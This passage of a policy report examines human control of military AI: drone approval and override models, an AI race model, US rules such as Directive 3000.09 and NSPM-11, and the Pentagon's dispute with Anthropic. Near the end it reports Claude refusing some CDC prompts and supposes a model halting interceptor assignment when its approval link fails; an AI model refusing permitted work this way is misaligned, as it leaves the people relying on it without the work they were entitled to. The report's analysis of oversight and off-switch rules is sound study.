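C and L are in the same units, such as the value of one successful strike. If a = 1, p = 0.02, c = 0.6 and C = 50, review saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 50 = 0.6 per action. If the loss from delay is 0.3, the army should keep review.

The table changes one number at a time and also shows a standing override, where the drone goes ahead unless the operator stops it. With the override, the operator catches only a fifth of wrong actions (c = 0.2) because they aren't studying each action, but almost nothing is lost to delay (L = 0.01).

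| Situation | Approval: benefit and loss | Keep approval? | Override: benefit and loss | Keep override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.60 and 0.30 | Yes | 0.20 and 0.01 | Yes |
| Delay costs more (L for approval = 0.8) | 0.60 and 0.80 | No | 0.20 and 0.01 | Yes |
| Software errs less often (p = 0.005) | 0.15 and 0.30 | No | 0.05 and 0.01 | Yes |
| Link works 40% of the time (a = 0.4) | 0.24 and 0.30 | No | 0.08 and 0.01 | Yes |

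Human approval disappears in all three changed cases, including the one where the software improves. When drones make fewer mistakes, an army has less reason to check them, even though each mistake is as bad as before. An army can therefore drop approval without caring any less about mistakes.

The override survives because, in the starting case, operators need to catch only slightly more than one wrong action in a hundred to justify it. But very fast engagements reduce c, since nobody can stop a strike that lasts half a second, and an abort button is useless at a = 0. Jamming can weaken the override more than it weakens approval, because a Lupynis pilot approves the target while the link still works but would need to abort later, when it may have failed. The model assumes that a drone without a link attacks anyway. If it has to return instead, the army loses the whole strike, L rises steeply,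 and approval becomes even harder to justify.

Commanders who can't reach a drone in flight can still ground later ones. The Modern War Institute essay that places control mainly with designers also proposes that operators watch for systemic failure, such as patterns of engagement that drift from what the designers expected. Its example is a white van that intelligence has loosely linked to a threat. An operator who sees the same weak cues as the software, but under stress and in a hurry, may well do no better at judging any one van. But a commander who learns that the morning's drones have hit five vans and no soldiers can ground the afternoon's drones. This would be too late for the five vans but could save many others, and jamming over the target won't prevent it as long as the reports get home.

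### Fear that a rival will automate first

The harm an armed force suffers by waiting for human approval depends partly on whether its rival also waits. If both sides wait, a delay of a few seconds does little harm to either, but if one side stops waiting, delay becomes more harmful to the other.

Suppose that L is 0.3 for each army while both require approval, but rises to 0.8 for an army whose enemy has dropped approval. If the benefit is 0.6, each army does best to keep approval while the other does and to drop it once the other has, so either choice can last once both armies have made it. An army might therefore drop approval only because it wrongly believes that its enemy has done so, and credible evidence of the enemy's restraint could prevent that.

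An army that fears a faster rival may be able to catch up by reorganising its headquarters while keeping its operators in place. In March 2026, a witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Russia's specialised drone command had sped up its kill chain (the steps from finding a target to hitting it) through better organisation.

The best-known formal model of such races concerns developers rather than armies. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0,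 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

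s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, both choose total safety and the risk disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. This is consistent with the point about evidence of restraint, which reassures a state that its enemy still requires human approval rather than revealing that the enemy's drones are nearly as good as its own.

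The race model may not fit weapons well, because it assumes that every cut in safety brings a team closer to winning, and an unreliable weapon gives its owner no such advantage. A drone that attacks the wrong trucks wastes warheads, and one that attacks its own side is worse than no drone. A reader's comment under *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, similarly argues that teams have to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. Ukraine's experience mostly supports this. Terminal guidance spread as it came to hit more targets, and the ministry did not recommend the one system that failed its trial. The race model also ends with the first winner, whereas armed forces can reverse course. American commanders did so when they restricted the Army's Patriot batteries after the second shootdown of 2003.

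The objection is much weaker for mistakes that hurt someone else. In the starting case, a wrong action caused a loss of 50. Suppose that 30 of this falls on civilians or allies, and that the army ignores it. By the army's own count, review then saves only 0.02 × 0.6 × 20 = 0.24 per action, less than the 0.3 lost to delay. It drops review, although keeping it would be better once everyone's losses are counted. Competition should therefore produce weapons that reliably hit the enemy, but it gives armies less reason to make them reliably spare bystanders unless law, allies or public opinion penalize them for those deaths.

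### The Pentagon's plans

American planners now cite two of these pressures, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI. The Pentagon did not publish its April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine, but Bloomberg News reviewed it. A new chapter foresees AI initiating actions under human monitoring, and adds that the two pressures "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

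The same document tells forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" also said that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

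The reply and the doctrine are compatible, since the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future. The Pentagon can also choose which decisions count as "critical." Existing American policy on autonomous weapons would not rule out the future the chapter describes. The doctrine is probably better evidence than a statement to a reporter of where planners think they are heading, but "may require" is a forecast, and the Pentagon has not committed itself to fully autonomous systems.

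On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to provide autonomous and robotic systems across the American forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Korea Times. A memorandum of the same day created Project Agincourt to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the command "remains a concept". The president can establish it under existing law, but Congress may need to take further action to give it the budget and buying powers that the Pentagon wants.

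The new command's start-up funding is also uncertain because it depends on a budget bill that may not pass, according to Myers (2026) in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. Still, the Pentagon's ambition is clear from its 2027 budget request, which included about $54 billion for its existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts.

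Project Agincourt's two stated objectives are to establish the Autonomous Warfare Command and to introduce a way of buying that connects developers directly with frontline units, according to a Pentagon statement in Report.az's *US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027* (2026). Neither concerns how much control people should keep. Competitions, exercises and combat use will help determine which systems the Pentagon deploys on a large scale. If the organisers score only hits, as Ukraine's trial did, a supplier gains nothing by building a better abort link. The organisers could also test the link by sending an ambulance down the road and ordering an abort halfway through the attack, which would give suppliers a reason to improve it.

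## What do United States rules require of military AI?

At least on paper, American rules require more of a weapon than hitting the right target. They come mainly from a Pentagon directive on weapons, a White House memorandum on all types of AI, and a defence bill that Congress was still negotiating in early December 2026. All three require some form of human control, but none requires a person to approve each strike.

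The oldest of these rules is directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. The directive sets out what a weapon must be able to do and who must agree before the armed forces build or use it. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told reporters that the new version was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon, Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

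### What a weapon must be able to do

The central clause requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. Under other clauses, those who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must use them with appropriate care and within the law of war, and the armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise such judgment. The duty to train may matter as much as the design, because the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software.

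The Department of Defense is more specific about limits of time and area. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within the period and place that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. For example, a commander might give a drone half an hour to attack trucks along ten kilometres of road. When the time runs out, the drone must stop or get further input, and if the enemy has jammed its radio, it must stop because it can't reach the operator.

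This works like an abort that needs no radio link, so jamming can't block it as it can an operator's abort command. It protects well against a drone that leaves its permitted area or stays too long. But it won't stop a drone that mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier within the permitted area and time. For that kind of error, the directive relies on testing and, for some weapons, on senior officials who must verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets.

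Interfaces must be easy for a trained operator to understand and must show the system's status. They should also make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system takes by itself. Such an interface should have warned the Patriot officer in 2003 that a launcher he ordered to "ready" would fire.

The directive also requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions, but no clause requires that an operator be able to stop every attack. A procedure for switching a drone off on the ground might satisfy the wording. Operator-supervised weapons, which someone can stop in time, are only one kind of autonomous weapon the directive defines, and it allows the other kinds if they meet its other conditions. American policy therefore permits a weapon that no human controls or supervises once it is in flight.

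### How safe is safe enough

Testers must try weapons in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. After a software change, they must check that the critical safety features still work. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the AI quickly, which matters when, for example, a commander has grounded a fleet of drones for hitting the wrong vans and needs it back in service.

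In the directive's glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The directive resolves this version of the always/never problem by letting officials decide what is "acceptable". But it defines failure broadly, to include jamming, decoys and other enemy tricks as well as software faults. So if a drone attacks a bus because the enemy deceived its sensors, its designer can't claim that it worked as intended. The Federation of American Scientists quoted much the same list of failures from the original directive.

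Even careful testing cannot rule out rare errors. If testers present a weapon with friendly aircraft 1,000 times and it never attacks one, they can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 0.3 per cent. But if the weapon then met friendly aircraft 41,000 times, the number of coalition sorties in Iraq in 2003, an error rate of 0.3 per cent would mean about 120 mistaken attacks. The directive's requirement to keep monitoring weapons after they enter service is therefore at least as important as the earlier tests.

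### Who must agree

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapons need approval again before they enter service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

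A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it substantially outside the earlier approval. "Substantially" is hard to define for software that learns. An army might retrain a drone's recognition software every week on new battlefield footage, and three senior officials could hardly review every update. Yet fifty small updates could together produce a very different weapon, even if no single update was substantial.

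The Department of Defense exempts several classes of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which would include a drone that homes in on a truck its pilot has chosen
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people on them against sudden or massed attack, provided that the targets are equipment rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way
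- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

These exemptions give designers a modest but clear incentive to include a standing override, because it saves time. A ship's defensive gun that a sailor can stop, for example, avoids the two rounds of senior review it would otherwise need.

The exemption for defensive weapons would probably cover a new system much like Patriot in automatic mode, even though Patriot's override did not save the F/A-18 pilot in 2003. An exempt weapon must still meet the rules on design, interfaces and testing, but the three senior officials do not have to examine whether its override would work in practice.

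The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for other weapons "in cases of urgent military need", if one of the four reviewing officials asks. The clause sets no time limit on a waiver. The weapon must still be designed for human judgment and tested, but the officials no longer review whether it was. Armed forces are most likely to ask for a waiver during a war, when the need for speed and jammed communications also give them the strongest reasons to loosen human control.

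### Most AI is not a weapon

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It would presumably also exclude the fibre-optic drones common in Ukraine, as long as a pilot steers them all the way. It covers only weapon systems, which excludes most general-purpose AI. For example, a language model that summarises intelligence reports does not need senior review. An AI agent that breaks into enemy computers does not need it either, however little supervision it has, because it is a cyberspace capability.

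The directive may not cover all software that helps choose targets. A weapon system can count as semi-autonomous under the directive because it points out possible targets to an operator or ranks them, but separate software at headquarters could do the same work and arguably not be covered. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and selects targets.

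There is a good case for making the directive clearly cover AI that recommends targets. An officer who approves fifty targets an hour from an AI's list has probably handed over more judgment than a pilot whose drone follows one chosen truck, yet the directive regulates the drone more clearly than the list. The limit is hard to set, because weather forecasts also affect where bombs fall and shouldn't need review by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A workable rule might cover software that proposes particular targets and exclude software that only supplies background.

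In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for the Pentagon's AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To be *governable*, AI must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The 2023 directive applies the principles to weapons, but they are worded to cover the Pentagon's AI capabilities generally, so a language model that summarises reports should be governable too.

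This principle is the closest thing in American military policy to a general off-switch rule. It depends on someone noticing that the system has gone wrong, and it includes no test for whether a system complies. Nearly three years after the principles were adopted, the directive told Pentagon offices to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for them, which suggests that a supplier in 2023 could not have looked up how to comply.

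Congress has begun to deal with general-purpose models separately. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The act also requires a committee of senior officials to make policy on the risks of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence.

### The president's four properties

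The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, is much broader than the directive. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security work, and requires all the AI they adopt, including cyber tools and office software, to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some its makers did not intend.

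Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model to summarise intercepted messages. The model is reliable if its summaries are accurate in ordinary use, and robust if they stay accurate when the messages are garbled or in an unfamiliar dialect. It is steerable if its developers can train it to indicate uncertainty instead of guessing. It is controllable if the agency can see what the model has produced, correct it, and stop using the model when errors increase.

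The White House sets no minimum standard for any of these. Its definition of controllability also doesn't mention people, so a developer who read only the definition could conclude that one AI system may monitor and correct another without human oversight. The White House probably didn't intend this, since the memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable and criticises America's competitors for disregarding human oversight.

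The memorandum also tells agencies to prioritize research that makes AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This clause comes closest to what alignment researchers hope for from military demand. Steerability probably needs the research most, because showing that a large model will pursue the right objectives in untested situations is an open scientific problem, whereas an abort button is easy to demonstrate. However, the clause specifies no funding amount and depends on what Congress provides.

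A related deadline may prove more useful than the general call for research. Defence and intelligence officials had to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October 2026, 120 days after the memorandum. Good tests would let contracts specify the four properties in testable terms. But some of the methods may be secret, and developers without a security clearance couldn't read those methods or build systems to meet them.

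The memorandum also has aims other than control. It orders agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", and does not explain what an agency should do if a new model is very capable but its steerability is uncertain. An official who waits for better evidence disobeys this order, but may break another instruction by not waiting. Delay is likely to get the official into trouble sooner, because lateness is much easier to measure than steerability.

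### The update to the directive

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public one. Nobody outside the government can tell what an update has changed or would change.

The Pentagon may be late with the update, or it may have issued it without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Keeping it secret would break with past practice, because the Pentagon published the 2023 directive. The memorandum separately called for a classified annex on sensitive questions, so some of the rules were always going to be secret.

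The instructions for the update require the new directive to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and to fit both the four properties and the policy of speeding up adoption. The update could therefore add steerability to the list of things that senior reviewers check, or it could exempt more weapons from review to save time. Just Security has argued for tighter definitions within the existing framework, which would be a smaller change than CSIS proposes.

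The White House also requires a review of the directive every year. AI changes quickly enough to justify this, and yearly reviews would let officials correct a bad rule before it did much damage. But officials could use the same reviews to relax a good rule just as easily, and a weapon that takes six years to develop might have to satisfy six versions of the directive.

### The Senate committee's bill

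Congress could give these requirements a firmer legal basis. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules for autonomous weapons and military AI in its version of the annual defence authorisation act for 2027, as summarised in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). The committee approved the bill in June by 18 votes to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*.

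The rules largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted that text and parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat. Kelly wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to keep autonomous weapons out of the armed forces.

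The bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds detail that the directive lacks. Systems would have to:

- let human operators supervise them
- include ways to intervene or terminate
- have fail-safes that allow manual control
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets

The requirement for a way to intervene would be the biggest change. A standing override now qualifies a weapon for an exemption, and the requirement would make one mandatory for weapons in general. The size of the change depends on the exact wording. S. 4682, a separate Senate bill with closely matching language (text on govinfo), requires these features only "to the maximum extent practicable", and requires supervision and intervention only "when appropriate given system design". Under those qualifiers, the maker of a long-range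 drone with no radio link could argue that an abort function isn't appropriate to its design. The law would then require an override mainly where designers already planned to include one.

The fail-safe clause in S. 4682 has a similar gap. It calls for manual control when the enemy has jammed or deceived a system. A pilot can take control if the enemy has jammed satellite navigation but the radio link still works. If the enemy has jammed the link, nobody can take control, and someone must have decided beforehand whether the drone should return, crash harmlessly or continue its attack. The directive's rule about ending an attack that exceeds its limits handles this case better.

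The committee's proposed incident repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Army could have benefited from one for Patriot before 2003. It would also cost little. Its main weakness is that units may not report embarrassing mistakes. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its records unless it has transmitted them first.

Testing would cost more under the bill. The bill relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to make sure that systems work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. If Congress passed the rules and accepted the cut, the office would have more testing to do with far fewer people.

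The bill's strictest rule would forbid using AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow AI to help select nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. The committee's text would also prohibit applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The word "appropriate" is as vague here as it is in the directive, so it is unclear whether this would ban fully autonomous killing.

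### Negotiations in November and December 2026

The House of Representatives passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons but does not come from the same text. The full Senate never voted on its committee's bill because Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the conflict with Iran. Staff from the two chambers still began reconciling the bills in September.

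The law firm Holland & Knight reported in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) that by mid-November the four committee leaders were about to hold their first meeting on the outstanding disputes, and that a vote was unlikely before December. The firm thought the act would probably pass, though the senior Democrat on the House committee was unsure whether President Trump would sign it. No agreed text or vote was publicly known by 4 December, so the AI rules were still unsettled.

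The firm's list of major disputes, which range from Iran to shipbuilding, does not include autonomous weapons. This could mean that the AI rules face little opposition, but it could also mean that negotiators could drop them with little objection. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress in October to include strong safeguards in the final act.

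The other danger is that the act will run out of time. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, told reporters he expected the act and the defence budget to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. In early December, budget negotiators were discussing a stopgap that would run into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). If the act waits for a full budget, the present Congress will end first and the act will lapse. The rules might do better in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, who helped write the rules, is in line to chair the Senate committee in January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

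### What happens if someone breaks the rules

| | Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Latest public version dates from January 2023 | In force since June 2026 | Under negotiation |
| Whom it binds | The Pentagon and armed services, for weapons | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies and other national security agencies, for all AI they adopt | The Pentagon, for autonomous weapons and military AI |
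| What it requires | Design for human judgment, limits of time and area, clear interfaces, testing, senior review of some weapons | AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | Supervision, means of intervention or termination, fail-safes, records, an incident repository, no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons |
| Who can waive it | The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in urgent need | Agency heads can keep an offending contractor for up to a year; no waiver of the four properties | The Arms Control Association mentions no waiver |
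| What happens on breach | No stated penalty; a weapon that fails senior review cannot proceed | Agencies must end contracts with repeat offenders, as far as the law permits | The Arms Control Association mentions no penalty |

The only stated penalty for a breach applies to suppliers. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies include the four properties and a ban on companies disabling systems that the armed forces depend on. An agency can make an exception for up to a year, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. A company that kept delivering AI nobody could correct might lose its government business.

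An agency that kept buying such AI would face no stated penalty, and the memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court. The agency would also decide whether its supplier had broken the rules, so an agency that badly needs a model has a strong incentive to find it controllable enough.

A statute would be harder to undo than a directive or memorandum, though it would not necessarily add a penalty. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and a president can replace a memorandum, as NSPM-11 replaced the previous administration's. If the Senate's rules become law, a future defence secretary who wants to avoid the override requirement will have to either persuade Congress to remove it or interpret the word "appropriate" loosely.

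## Who should hold control: the military user or the developer?

NSPM-11's ban on companies disabling military AI followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, about whether a developer may forbid lawful uses of its model. During the dispute, the Pentagon tried to expel Anthropic as a supplier.

### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI also won prototype contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*.

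The armed forces used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on *all lawful uses*, a contract term that would let it use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so exempting Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

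Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

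Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. Hegseth allowed six months for the change, and American forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

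### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. The older law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Lin struck down the designation under that law, along with the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

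The Pentagon's case had rested on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it can't access, alter or shut down a deployed copy of Claude, or see what the Pentagon asks it. The government then conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the only basis left for its case was its lack of trust in the company. Lin noted that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

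The case under the second law, passed in 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

On 25 September the same three judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers suppliers who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the law can apply to a supplier with no bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply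 Chain Risk* (2026).

The two rulings partly reflect the different wording of the two laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin thought it was because Anthropic had criticised the Pentagon in public, while the majority thought it was because Anthropic had refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential.

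Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to stop an American company from openly building safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a security threat, MeriTalk reported.

Michael's later comments lend her warning some support. On CNBC on 20 November he said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", according to Freedom Bunker. The Pentagon does have a problem that it can't solve just by switching suppliers, because its contractors can build Claude into their own products. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and found nothing in the record to explain why the Pentagon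 considered those rules inadequate.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. Those reversals show that the court is willing to step in, but they don't show how often it declines to.

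For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while other federal agencies may use it. The government has been less consistent than the label suggests. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in April. Mythos is a newer Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities.

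### A model that refuses

Anthropic could not use a deployed copy of Claude to enforce its contract terms, but it could train the next version to decline certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He called the prospect of overly constrained models shutting down during operations "deeply sobering", Military Times reported.

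Suppose a headquarters assigns interceptors to incoming missiles using a language model trained not to take part in killing without human approval. If the line to the approving officer fails, the model might stop assigning interceptors while the missiles are still coming. The officer needs the system to act, so an abort button wouldn't help.

There is little evidence that Claude would do this in a war. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users wanted. The government's briefs to Lin relied on one such case, in which Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. That is reasonable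 for a public health agency, but a missile crew would not have time to ask for a fix.

The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Michael was probably describing the same episode when he said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a Pentagon software supplier. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

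The Pentagon can test a model for refusals before relying on it. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version of Claude with prompts that imitate real work, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. These tests should catch refusals that occur in routine use, but they could easily miss one that happens only when an unusual order arrives while communications are down.

A model without deliberate restrictions can also behave unexpectedly. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply to every supplier's language models. Changing supplier may remove Anthropic's restrictions, but models will stay unpredictable until developers learn to make them more steerable.

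The majority feared failures of "always", in which a weapon doesn't fire when it should, whereas Anthropic mainly feared failures of "never" in autonomous weapons. It told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including their unusual cases and ways of failing. Lin recorded this as Anthropic's belief without ruling on whether it was correct.

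Ukraine's AI-guided drones don't disprove Anthropic's claim that current language models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, because software that recognises and follows a vehicle does a much narrower job than a language model. But if later models prove reliable enough, Anthropic will need another reason to refuse. Its objection to mass surveillance is more durable because it rests on people's rights, and a more reliable model would only make the surveillance more effective.

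### What NSPM-11 takes from developers

In June the White House turned the Pentagon's worry about suppliers into general policy. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. Companies must also be unable to disable or degrade such a system, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a demand for no "kill switches".

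The clause concerns what a company is able to do, so a promise never to use the switch might not be enough. Anthropic would apparently have met this part of the requirement already, because it had no access to deployed copies of Claude. Suppliers that run a model on their own computers would find this much harder to meet, because they could cut off the service whatever their contract said. Taken literally, the clause would require the government to run its most important models on machines it controls. But it lets agencies use "contractual clauses or other means", so they may accept a firm promise.

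The clause is less clear about models trained to refuse certain requests. A model that refuses to plan an attack prevents that use, but its developer has no continuing power over the army's copy. An agency could still follow the D.C. Circuit's majority and treat the training as a way of controlling the system.

NSPM-11's rule on ending contracts with repeat offenders also covers contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies may end a contract "for default", meaning the supplier failed to perform, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. A supplier could therefore lose a contract without breaching it. The memorandum doesn't specify whether insisting on restrictions during negotiations counts as a pattern of conduct.

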